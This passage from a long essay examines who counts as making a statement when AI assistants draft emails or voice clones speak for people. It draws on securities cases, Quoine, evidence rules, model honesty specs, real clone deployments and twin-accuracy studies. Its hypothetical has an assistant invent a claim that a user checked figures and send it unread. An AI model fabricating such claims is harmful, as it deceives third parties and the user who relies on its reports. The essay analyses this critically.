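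The fourth case reverses who has the relevant information. Maya dictates the sentence in good faith. She did go through a spreadsheet on Monday, but it was last month's copy. The assistant has a file history that shows this, but nothing led it to compare the history with what she said, and Maya doesn't check the history either. The assistant delivers the sentence, and nobody believes it is false.

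On Green and Michel's standard, a system believes only what it treats as how the world is, so having access to a log that it never opened would not mean that the assistant believed what the log said. The case would be different if the assistant had read the file history a minute earlier, while attaching the report. It would then have had both facts available, and a competent assistant would have told Maya that she might have checked the wrong file.

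The accounts of assertion disagree most about this case. If an assertion only has to be sincere, Maya did nothing wrong. If she must assert only what she knows, she broke the rule, although a defender of the rule can say she had a good excuse. On the commitment account, what was in her mind when she spoke matters less. The client may ask how she knows, and she has to take the statement back when the file history comes to light.

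Whether Maya was negligent depends on how easily she could have found out and whether she had any reason to doubt herself. People often misremember which version of a file they read, and nobody expects them to check their memory before every email. But her assistant could have compared the files in seconds if she had asked. As such checks get easier, it becomes harder to excuse someone who skips them before saying something a client will rely on. The manufacturer may also deserve some blame if its assistant can detect that a user is about to send a false statement but isn't built to mention it.

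### Who made the statement

American courts have dealt with a similar division of labour in securities fraud cases. Securities fraud rules apply to statements made in connection with buying or selling investments, so they wouldn't govern Maya's email, but the cases show what happens when courts have to pick one maker for a statement that several parties worked on.

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered mutual fund prospectuses suggesting that the funds would discourage market timing, a way of exploiting out-of-date fund prices at other investors' expense. New York's attorney general alleged in 2003 that secret deals allowed the practice. Investors in Janus Capital Group sued that company and its subsidiary, which managed the funds day to day and had helped write the prospectuses. They relied on a federal rule that forbids anyone to "make"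 an untrue statement of a material fact.

The Court decided in 2011, by five votes to four, that the management company hadn't made the statements. It defined the maker as "the person or entity with ultimate authority over the statement", including what it says and whether and how to communicate it. Anyone else can only suggest what to say. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the management company to a speechwriter, since the speaker controls what she finally says and gets the credit or blame for it. The investors compared it to a playwright whose lines an actor delivers, but the Court rejected this because the fund was a separate legal entity with its own board. The majority said that attributing a statement to someone is ordinarily strong evidence that they alone made it.

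By this test Maya is the maker of the message she reads and sends. She is probably also the maker of the one she never reads, because it carries her name and she could have demanded to see it first, changed the instructions or disconnected the account. The fund's authority was rather formal too, since all its officers also worked for the management company. But a person can have ultimate authority over a sentence without knowing that it exists, so the test is much better at identifying who is answerable for a statement than who told the client something.

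It also can't show who lied. Investors who sue under this rule have to prove intent to deceive as well as a false statement. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer asked what would happen if "guilty management" wrote a false prospectus and fooled an innocent board. He thought nobody could then be found to have made a materially false statement, because the managers would lack the authority and the board wouldn't know anything was wrong. The majority left open whether another provision might cover people who act through innocent intermediaries.

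In Breyer's example, someone lies deliberately and may escape liability under the majority's rule. But if the assistant misread Maya's calendar, Maya had authority over the statement and didn't intend to deceive anyone, and the assistant can't be sued, whatever intent it had, because it isn't a person. A fraud claim would therefore fail, which seems right because nobody set out to deceive the client. The client was still told something false, and would do better to claim that Maya was careless, much as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada.

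The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of the gap that *Janus* had left. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors false statements that his boss had supplied, and put his own name and phone number on the emails. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Persons Who Do Not Make Misstatements Can Nevertheless Be Liable for Other Securities Fraud Violations* explains that an appeals court didn't count him as the maker of the statements, because someone who signs an email may be publishing a statement for another person who retains authority over it. But Lorenzo knew that the emails contained untruths, and the Supreme Court held that sending them with intent to defraud fell under other parts of the rule, which forbid deceptive schemes and practices. Breyer wrote the opinion for a 6–2 majority, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange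 Commission*.

The same reasoning applies outside securities law, so Maya's position can change after the message is sent. Suppose she finds the invented sentence on Wednesday, when the client asks for another copy to show the board. If she forwards it without comment, she is knowingly passing on a false statement. The client could already complain that she was careless, and can now complain that she was dishonest, even though she has added no words of her own.

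### Whose knowledge counts when programs deal

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal, though the case concerned a mistake rather than a lie. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, and the program lost access to outside prices. Few orders remained. The exchange's software then flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a firm whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

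Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority looked at Maxime Boonen, who had written B2C2's software. The programs were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so their actions reflected their programmers' decisions. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. They found that he had mainly wanted to protect his firm from unexpected events, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

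This doesn't apply directly to Maya's case, because nobody who programmed her assistant knew anything about her figures. Language models may also respond differently to the same request, and *Quoine* doesn't decide how the law should treat such systems. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for an artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses mistakes in contracts made by such systems without a human in the loop.

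The person in Boonen's position is probably Maya, since she set the assistant its task. The majority's ruling on timing is then useful, because it considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. Someone might discover a problem later and leave the program running to profit from it. Suppose Maya learns on Tuesday that her assistant has been telling clients about checks nobody made. Clients like these messages, so she changes nothing, and another one goes out on Wednesday. She has never read it, but she knew roughly what it would say and that it would be false. I find it hard to see any difference, other than her absence, between this and lying to the client in person.

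The court also treated wilful blindness as actual knowledge. It called this "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. This would cover someone who gives an AI a goal that invites falsehoods and deliberately never opens her sent mail. It wouldn't cover someone who is just too busy to look, since she is at most negligent.

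Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what Boonen would have believed if he had known the circumstances of the trades. The answer was fairly clear, because Boonen had sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" when he saw the trades the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who use them shouldn't have to accept results that anyone would recognise as an error.

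His test combines the separate pieces of Maya's knowledge. If somebody had shown her the sentence about Monday, she would have seen at once that it was false. That can't make her a liar, because she would have known this only if she had looked. But it seems a good test of whether she may keep what she gained from the sentence. If the client agreed to pay a bill because the figures had supposedly been checked, Maya shouldn't hold the client to that agreement on the grounds that she didn't know about the message when it was sent.

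### Using the message as evidence against her

Suppose the report contained a serious error, and the client claims that Maya knew about it by Monday. The client's evidence is the message saying that she checked the figures that day. Maya now says that she never did. Courts in the United States normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current hearing that someone offers to prove that what it says is true. But under Rule 801(d)(2) in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a statement isn't hearsay if the client offers it against Maya and one of these is true:

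- she made it herself;
- she showed that she adopted it or believed it to be true;
- a person whom she had authorised to speak on the subject made it;
- her agent or employee made it, during that relationship and on a matter within its scope.

(The rule also covers statements by co-conspirators. An amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress, with an effective date of 1 December 2026, changes only the part of Rule 801 about witnesses' earlier statements.)

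If Maya read the draft and sent it, the message is hers or she adopted it, even if she didn't know the facts first-hand. In *Pillsbury Co. v. Cleaver-Brooks*, a man who had signed every page of a serviceman's report said his signature didn't vouch for what other people had told the serviceman. The Eighth Circuit replied that it had already held that someone can adopt another person's statement without personal knowledge.

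The rules are harder to apply to the unread message. They define a statement as a *person's* assertion, so the assistant can't be the authorised speaker or the employee. A court could say that Maya made the statement with a tool, or that the message is only a machine's output, in which case the ban on hearsay wouldn't apply. Internet Cases, a legal blog, describes an insurance dispute in which the policyholder objected that a report on wind speeds, which a system had produced with the help of AI, was hearsay. The court rejected the objection.

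That approach works for wind speeds because an expert can describe how the system measures them and show that its results are accurate, which is one way the rules allow such evidence to be authenticated. It works much less well for a sentence about what Maya did on Monday. If the assistant invented the check, the client can't show that the sentence came from a reliable process. A student post on a Pace University blog suggests that the law may eventually need a separate category for AI output.

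Under the rule, a statement by an authorised speaker or agent doesn't by itself prove that the speaker had the authority. Even if the judge admits the message, the jury doesn't have to believe it. Maya can testify that she spent Monday on something else and produce her assistant's log to support her testimony. The rule governs which statements the client may use against her, whether or not they are honest.

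### Whether the model is being dishonest

AI companies face a similar question when they decide how honest their models should be. If a model writes "I checked the figures on Monday" for Maya, the sentence is false if "I" means the model but may be true if "I" means Maya.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, so persuasive writing or arguing one side at a user's request doesn't count as lying. But its standards for good professional work include not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one is working for. In 2025, the rule against lying in OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was worded mainly as a duty to the user, whom the assistant should not mislead by default. Maya's client isn't the user, so that wording alone doesn't protect the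 client, although the Model Spec's separate limits on helping with illegal conduct would rule out outright fraud.

A draft doesn't seem to be the model's own sincere assertion. Kevin Lewis didn't have to believe what Obama wanted said, and a ghostwriter has even less need to believe what she writes, because she doesn't present the words to anyone as her own. But if the model tells Maya, "I've used only what's in your notes," it is speaking to her in its own voice about its own work, and that is a sincere assertion if a model can make any. A false report of that kind may do more harm than a false sentence in the draft, because she relies on it to decide how carefully to read.

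But drafts are excused because somebody else will decide whether to assert their contents. Maya makes that decision when she reads the draft. If the assistant sends the message without her reading it, there may be nobody who does, and then the sentence about Monday isn't covered by a standard limited to the model's own assertions or by one limited to Maya's. A rule against deceiving third parties would still cover it, because the client ends up with the same false belief no matter whose assertion it is.

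Such a rule shouldn't require the assistant to investigate what Maya tells it. If she says she checked the figures, it can normally take her word for it, as a secretary would. If its own records contradict her, it should tell her before it sends anything. If she has said nothing about the figures and it has only a calendar entry, it could leave out the claim that she checked them, or write that the check was in her calendar for Monday, which is true.

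## Clones made with the person's consent

If a clone calls Maya's client and says "I checked the figures on Monday" in her voice, the client will take "I" to mean Maya. A human spokesperson can't use "I" to mean the person they speak for, which is why Kevin Lewis had to say "Obama". The clone's "I" purports to refer to the person it copies, who may be asleep or in another meeting.

Recordings, actors and interpreters also say "I" for somebody else. In a recording, "I" refers to the person recorded, and she did say the sentence. On stage, "I" refers to the character, and nobody is asserting anything to the audience. A court interpreter says "I" for the witness, but only after the witness has spoken. A clone that reads out a text Maya has approved is much like a recording of her. One that composes its own answers is more like an impressionist using her voice and manner to say sentences she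 never chose.

Maya could appoint an impressionist to take her calls, but an impressionist would be an odd spokesperson. Ludwig says a spokesperson lets someone represent himself to an audience "when he is not present", whereas a client who hears Maya's voice thinks she is present. The clone can correct this by announcing what it is, but then "I" has to refer to two things. In "I'm Maya's AI clone, and I checked the figures on Monday", the first "I" refers to the software, and the second has to refer to Maya for the sentence to be true. Listeners can follow such shifts, as they do with interpreters. They will have more trouble with "I think Friday should be fine", which could be Maya's opinion or the software's guess at it.

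### Permission to copy and authority to speak

Suppose Maya signs this form for her firm: "I agree that the firm may create a digital replica of my voice and appearance and use it to communicate with clients." She can't then complain that the firm copied her voice, but she hasn't agreed to stand behind what the replica tells people. Her consent permits the firm to use the replica and doesn't by itself give anyone the power to commit her. In the same way, if she let a bank put her photograph on a poster, she wouldn't be telling the public that its mortgages are cheap.

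To give the clone authority to speak for her, the form would have to settle more under each of its headings.

| Heading | Enough to permit use of her likeness | Needed to let the clone commit her |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The general purpose, such as client calls | Which statements and promises count as hers, for instance delivery dates but not fees |
| Audiences | Where the replica may appear | Who may rely on it, and how they learn that they may |
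| Duration | When the firm must stop using it | When her authority ends, and who keeps the promises made before then |
| Review | Whether she approves of how it looks and sounds | Whether she sees the words first, or gets a record soon enough to correct them |
| Withdrawal | How she can have it switched off | How people who have already dealt with it find out |

The topics a clone may speak about are the hardest to settle. Maya could let the clone confirm delivery dates and promise to meet them, but neither the clone nor an assistant could learn from a list of topics what she did on Monday.

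The form also has to specify whom the clone speaks for. If the firm writes the clone's instructions and Maya can't change them, a promise made in her voice seems to be the firm's, and she has only lent her voice, as an actor in an advertisement does. The client can't tell from the voice whose promise it is, but the difference will matter a great deal to Maya if she leaves and the firm keeps using the clone.

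*Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be the moral and legal owners of their AI twins, which it calls "intimate extensions of the individual". That would help Maya take the clone with her. But a person can own a clone without owning its words in the way Hobbes's author owns an actor's words, just as someone can own a printing press without asserting everything that customers print on it.

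### Who chose the words

In December 2023 Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison. His party, which was campaigning for an election, held an online rally that included a speech of about four minutes in a cloned version of his voice. The party said it had expanded the speech, in his style, from notes he sent through his lawyers. Captions labelled the voice as AI. After the vote in February 2024, the party used the cloned voice again, this time to claim victory.

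If the party's account is right, Khan decided the main points and other people wrote the sentences, so he made the speech's main claims but could disown a minor detail. The same is true of any politician with a speechwriter, but Khan didn't deliver the speech himself and may not have been able to check the final text. The cloned voice was no evidence that he had authorised the speech. Recognising a politician's voice on the radio used to be a good reason to think he had spoken, but supporters at this rally had only the party's word that Khan had authorised what they heard, like someone dealing with Hobbes's actor, who claims a commission that the other side can't inspect.

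Company executives have used clones with tighter scripts. In May 2025 Eric Yuan, the chief executive of Zoom, had an avatar deliver his opening remarks on the company's quarterly results, and Sebastian Siemiatkowski of the payments company Klarna used one in a video about Klarna's results. An executive who approves a script and has an avatar read it has made the statement, because the avatar only replaces him on camera. The same year, Klarna opened a telephone line where customers could talk to an AI version of Siemiatkowski. He had let it use his voice, but he couldn't have approved its answers, because they depended on what the callers said.

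In August 2025, Mark Sewards, a Labour MP from Leeds, adopted a clone built by a local start-up called Neural Voice. It answers constituents' questions in his voice and introduces itself as an AI version of him. When the clone repeats a policy position that Sewards has published, the constituent learns something he did assert, though elsewhere. The clone may also state a fluent position on a question he hasn't addressed, but then nobody has taken that position. If the clone says "I'll look into it", Sewards could make that promise his own by arranging for his office to read every such request and act on it.

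Across these cases, the more time a clone saves the person, the less of its speech the person has approved in advance. Yuan still had to approve a script, while Sewards's clone can talk to constituents all night. Some clones may go further. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* describes AI agents that can advise and even negotiate on behalf of a human "principal". An approved script would be of little use in a negotiation, because much of what the clone has to say depends on the other side's offers.

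### The Dennett model

A clone that improvises would be less worrying if it reliably said what the person would have said. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran an early test of this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). They fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, such as whether humans could ever build a robot with beliefs. For each question, they kept four of the model's answers, without selecting for quality, and asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

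Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to be right 80 percent of the time, but the 25 experts were right 51 percent of the time. Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog did almost as well, with 4.8 correct answers out of ten. People recruited from an online research platform got 1.2 out of five, which is close to chance. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, one person got nine of the ten questions right and nobody got all ten.

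The test measured whether people could tell the machine's answers from Dennett's. An answer can sound like Dennett but contain a claim he rejects, so his own verdict is more useful. He told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or missed his views completely, and that a few of the best contained something he "would sign on to without further ado".

His "would" matters because Dennett hadn't asserted those answers when the model produced them. He could have adopted them afterwards, as a politician adopts a speechwriter's draft, but only after reading them and picking them out from the nonsense. The experts, who knew his work very well, often couldn't tell his answers from the model's.

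Dennett's consent was also unusually specific. The researchers agreed not to publish any of the model's text without his approval, and outsiders couldn't use the model directly. Anna Strasser, one of the researchers, later reported with Jurgis Karpus that the agreement also ruled out keeping the model after his death, and that the team deleted it after he died in 2024. The agreement covered audience, review and duration better than most consent forms would, but it didn't authorize the model to speak for him, so readers couldn't have held Dennett to its answers.

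### How well models predict individual people

Later researchers have compared models' answers with those of the people they copy. In the best-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, built an AI agent from each interview, and gave the agents and the people the same social survey. They reported that the agents were 85 percent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on personality clones, explains that this figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If you give the same answer 80 percent of the time and your agent matches you 68 percent of the time, it scores 85 percent. Agents given only people's demographic details scored about 70 percent, so the interviews improved accuracy.

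Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were less impressed by the twins they tested in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions. They measured accuracy, which is how close a twin's answer came to the person's, with 1 as a perfect score. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

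| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The earlier answers made the twins only slightly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. They improved the correlation more, but it was still weak, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. A twin can be fairly accurate while knowing little about the individual because people answer many questions similarly.

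Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate what is typical from what is personal. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average and Maya rates it at 85, a deviation of 25 points. Part of a deviation like this is noise, which would change if she answered again next month, and the rest is stable. In a dataset where more than 2,000 people had answered some questions twice, 61 percent of the variation in deviations was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as a person's liking jazz and disliking cilantro, rather than a general habit of giving high or low ratings.

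The language model recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the average answer of other people predicted a person's answer better than the model did. The model did use some information about individuals, because its predictions got much worse when the researchers swapped them between people. But richer descriptions of a person helped only a little, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Further training on people's answers made the predictions vary more, much as real answers do, but made them worse at capturing what was particular to each person, so a clone could seem more lifelike while becoming less like the person it copies.

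*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports much the same problem with personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tested stayed close to what people typically answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and answering a survey is different from talking to a client on the phone. A clone that had read all of Maya's work email might do better on questions about her work. Ahn and colleagues' results give this some support. The model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific part on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than a hundredth of it on other questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the descriptions lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Either way, a clone that predicts Maya well on one topic may predict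 her very poorly on the next, even though it will sound like her on both.

### Predicting a statement and making one

Even if Maya's clone were always right about what she would say, it wouldn't follow that she had said it. Maya would say many things if the right person asked, but she never says most of them. She might admit to an old friend over a drink that the client's managing director is a fool. If her clone told the client this, it would be right about her opinion, but it would be revealing something she has been careful for years not to tell the client.

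Promises also begin at a particular time. Maya would certainly have agreed on Tuesday to deliver a report by Friday, but the client didn't ask, so she owes nothing on Friday. Being asked can also make someone think. Maya might start to say "Friday" out of habit, remember her daughter's school play, and say "Monday". A perfect predictor would foresee the change of mind, but unless someone asks her, nobody has actually weighed the play against the report. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, worry about AI that "intercepts" people's initiatives in this way by anticipating what they will do. They suggest that users should be able to recognise what an assistant does as something they would or could have done themselves. That is a reasonable standard for an assistant, but a person can recognise an action as the sort of thing they do without having done it.

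A clone can also correctly predict what a person would say and still get the facts wrong. In Ludwig's example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the belfry to tell Paul Revere that the British are coming by land. The signal is useful because the sexton will hang one lantern only if they are. Maya's "I checked the figures" is likewise useful because she normally says it only when she has checked them. A clone may say it because Maya usually says it at that point in a call, even if nobody has checked the figures.

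### The case for counting the clone's words as hers

When Maya is on the phone herself, her answers come from her memories, beliefs and habits, often before she has thought about them, and we still say that she gave them. If a clone's answers come from the same beliefs and habits, and she set it up for this purpose, it isn't obvious why her brain has to produce the words. People who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease can already talk through a synthetic copy of their own voice, with software that suggests the next word, and we regard them as the speakers. One could see a clone as the same device predicting whole answers instead of single words.

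*Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) offers a theory that supports this view. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, beliefs, desires and intentions that link a person at one time to a person at another. Since connectedness comes in degrees, Karpus and Strasser suggest that a replica whose behaviour depends on someone's beliefs and desires might carry at least a "sliver" of that person, even if the replica isn't conscious.

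They don't decide whether consciousness is necessary. Even if it is, they think the replica could pass slivers of a person on to other people, as Parfit's books do to readers who come to share his views. They admit that some people will find this absurd. But if they are right, Maya has a real connection to her clone that she wouldn't have to a stranger who imitated her voice well. They also say that if we treat replicas as extensions of ourselves, we can claim what the replicas produce but must accept responsibility for its effects, at least if we consented to the replicas.

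This is a good reason to take a clone's errors seriously as errors about someone, but it is less convincing as an account of who is speaking. A reader who has absorbed Parfit's views may be slightly connected to him, but when she gives a lecture, Parfit doesn't assert what she says. Connectedness also exists whether or not the person agreed to the replica. If it were enough for assertion, someone could secretly build an accurate copy of Maya and commit her to what it said. Karpus and Strasser themselves find it "rather repugnant" that a strong connection might make people responsible for replicas they never agreed to. So Maya must also authorize the copy, and once she has, that authorization can commit her to what even a poor copy says.

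The person with motor neurone disease is different because she chooses what to say, even when the software suggests a whole sentence. As the software predicts further ahead, she has fewer decisions to make, and there may be no exact point at which a suggestion becomes a clone's own answer. But if the device answers questions while she is asleep, she isn't deciding anything. If she had promised in advance to stand by its answers, people could hold her to them, but only because of her promise, not because the device predicted her well.

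### Which Maya the clone should follow

A clone meant to say what Maya would say also has to be a copy of her at a particular time. In one of the Dennett model's answers, his book *Freedom Evolves* was due to appear the next year, but it had come out in 2003, almost twenty years before the experiment. Dennett could have truthfully given that answer before the book came out, and the model had learned from texts he wrote over several decades.

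Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a similar difficulty for AI advisers that learn a user's values, and calls it the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow the user's current hopes about what kind of person to become. Those hopes are often vague or contradictory, and they change. When someone stops acting on a value, it can be hard to tell whether they have abandoned it or are only having a bad week. Lang suggests that the adviser should discuss such discrepancies with the user instead of settling them alone.

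A clone usually talks to other people, so it can't ask Maya to settle the matter in mid-conversation. If it learned from her calls over the past five years, it may offer the discounts she gave when she was new and nervous. If it follows the person she would like to be, it will promise punctual work. It would say "You will have the corrected report by Friday", and the actual Maya would have to stay up on Thursday night to finish it.

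When the clone makes statements that are supposed to commit Maya, it should follow her present views, because the present Maya is the one who can give it authority, correct it and do what it promises. But it learned from her past material, so she has to tell it when she changes her mind. An old view can still be worth hearing if the clone says when she held it. A student might learn a lot from Dennett's 1991 views, provided that nobody presents them as his views in 2022.

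### When a clone is permissible

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call copies like these digital duplicates. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, define them as AI models designed to emulate real people, and add that they can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology. In 2024 Danaher and Nyholm proposed what they call a minimally viable permissibility principle, which is meant to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. It makes it permissible to create and use a duplicate if five conditions hold:

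- the person gives informed consent to the duplicate and to its continuing use;
- the duplicate does at least some good;
- people who deal with it know what it is;
- someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person to be there.

Danaher and Nyholm want the person to be able to try out the duplicate before others use it, and to withdraw consent later. They expect the condition about risks to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Their example for the last condition is a busy husband or wife who sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening. The spouse wants to talk to somebody, but mainly wants their partner to listen. Tech Policy Press suggests backing the conditions with enforceable legal rights and suitable systems for handling personal data.

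A clone can satisfy the principle without being able to commit anybody, because the principle concerns whether people may make and use the clone. Maya might let her firm use a clone of her to train new staff, who practise difficult phone calls with it. This satisfies the principle because she has agreed, the clone is useful, everyone knows what it is, and nobody needs the real Maya. But if the clone tells a trainee that the report will be ready on Friday, Maya has promised nothing. A clone can also violate the principle and still commit someone. If Maya has a clone call a client with her exact words and pretend to be her, the call breaks the condition about openness. She has still told the client what the clone said, and has also misled the client about who was on the line.

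The openness condition would need to go further for clones that do speak for people. Karpus and Strasser recommend that a replica always make clear that it is at most a partial extension of the person and may say things very different from what the person would have said. They would also like it to disclose how strong the connection is, although they admit this would be hard to measure. Maya's client, more practically, needs to know whether Maya will honour the date.

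### Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey, speaking in his voice, told Horcasitas that in another life the two of them could probably have been friends, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. She said she wasn't ready to forgive Horcasitas herself but was sure her brother would have been.

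The likeness began by saying that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI that uses my picture and my voice profile". In that sentence, "I" referred to the recreation and "my" to the dead man. The family was open about what the likeness was, and nobody in court could have thought that Pelkey was alive. The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, the maximum, as the family had asked. The prosecution had wanted a year less.

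Pelkey had never agreed to any of this. A person can arrange before he dies for someone to speak for him afterwards, and if Pelkey had left his sister a message for whoever killed him, the likeness could have delivered it. Danaher and Nyholm think that anyone who wants to duplicate a person after death should normally get consent while that person is alive, and that the dead person's interest in the matter weakens as the decades pass. Pelkey had been dead for less than four years. Unlike Obama or Maya, he can't come forward and deny that he said the words, and he can't adopt them either, even if they are exactly what he would have said.

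Wales made the statement, and as Pelkey's sister she was a good judge of what he would have thought. But forgiveness is more than an opinion that someone else can report. Even if Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas, only he could do it, and he never had the chance. Wales could have stood up and said, "I believe my brother would have forgiven you." That would have been her own assertion, and anyone who doubted it could have asked her how she knew.

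## Whom people hold responsible: the experiments

The judge who sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas knew he was watching an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, but still said he had heard forgiveness in it. People who get a message usually form a view of the sender, decide whether to rely on the message, and get annoyed with somebody if it turns out to be wrong, all without working out who asserted what. Researchers were running experiments on these reactions before ChatGPT existed. The results bear on whose assertion a message is because, on Ludwig's account, a spokesperson's words commit the principal only if the audience accepts the practice.

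### Two early findings

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had 113 students exchange phone messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner followed a script and, in half the conversations, refused to agree. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app that offered ready-made replies to tap. Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

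When the talks failed, students on WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5 percent of the responsibility on average, and students on Allo gave 64.0 percent. The app accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in these answers. When the talks succeeded, the app made no difference. Students took about the same share themselves on both apps, so those on Allo seem to have shifted some of their partner's responsibility to the AI, although the partner never used a suggested reply.

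Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, as the operators did after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Here the term is reversed, because a machine took some of the blame for a person. But only the students on Allo could assign a share to the AI, and people given three options may assign some blame to each. The AI's average share must have been about 16 percent for the figures to add up to 100, but it falls to 7.5 percent without the most extreme answers. A few of the 24 students in that group apparently blamed it heavily and the rest hardly at all.

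Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied senders in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. They asked 30 people to post four postcards from New York on a website. Each participant wrote one card alone, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one AI card, chose another from three options, and received the third as it was. They then marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI. The way participants got the text had a very large effect on these ratings, accounting for about two thirds of the variation after allowing for other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.67). Participants mostly felt that the AI's cards belonged to the AI, even the one they could edit. Yet for each kind of AI card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author.

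A second study, with 96 people, makes this look less like concealment. Its form listed possible authors, including "AI", and 71 people credited the AI. Some people in the first study may have left the AI out because the form gave them an empty name box and it didn't occur to them to put a machine in it. When the researchers said that a person called Sasha had written the card, 79 people gave credit. One explained, "We don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

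People can also feel that a text belongs to somebody else and still have to answer for it, as politicians with speechwriters do. And the postcards described a trip that nobody had taken, so the people who signed them weren't vouching for much.

### Apologies, thanks and work emails

Newer studies mostly measure what readers think of the sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine receiving a short message from John, a friend who organised neighbourhood events with them. John thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them for a failure. GPT-4 wrote every message, but only half the participants saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the message. The participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

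| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point for an apology and slightly less for thanks. The small rises for boasting and blaming could be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, whether the message is kind or unkind. The evidence is better for kind messages, but the idea suggests another explanation of the lifeboat experiment. Students may have treated the partner's stubbornness as weaker evidence of what the partner was like because an AI was involved, without blaming the AI.

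Participants were fairly charitable about John's reasons. They most often guessed that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of the 145 reasons the researchers counted concerned his character. However, they rated him as less competent.

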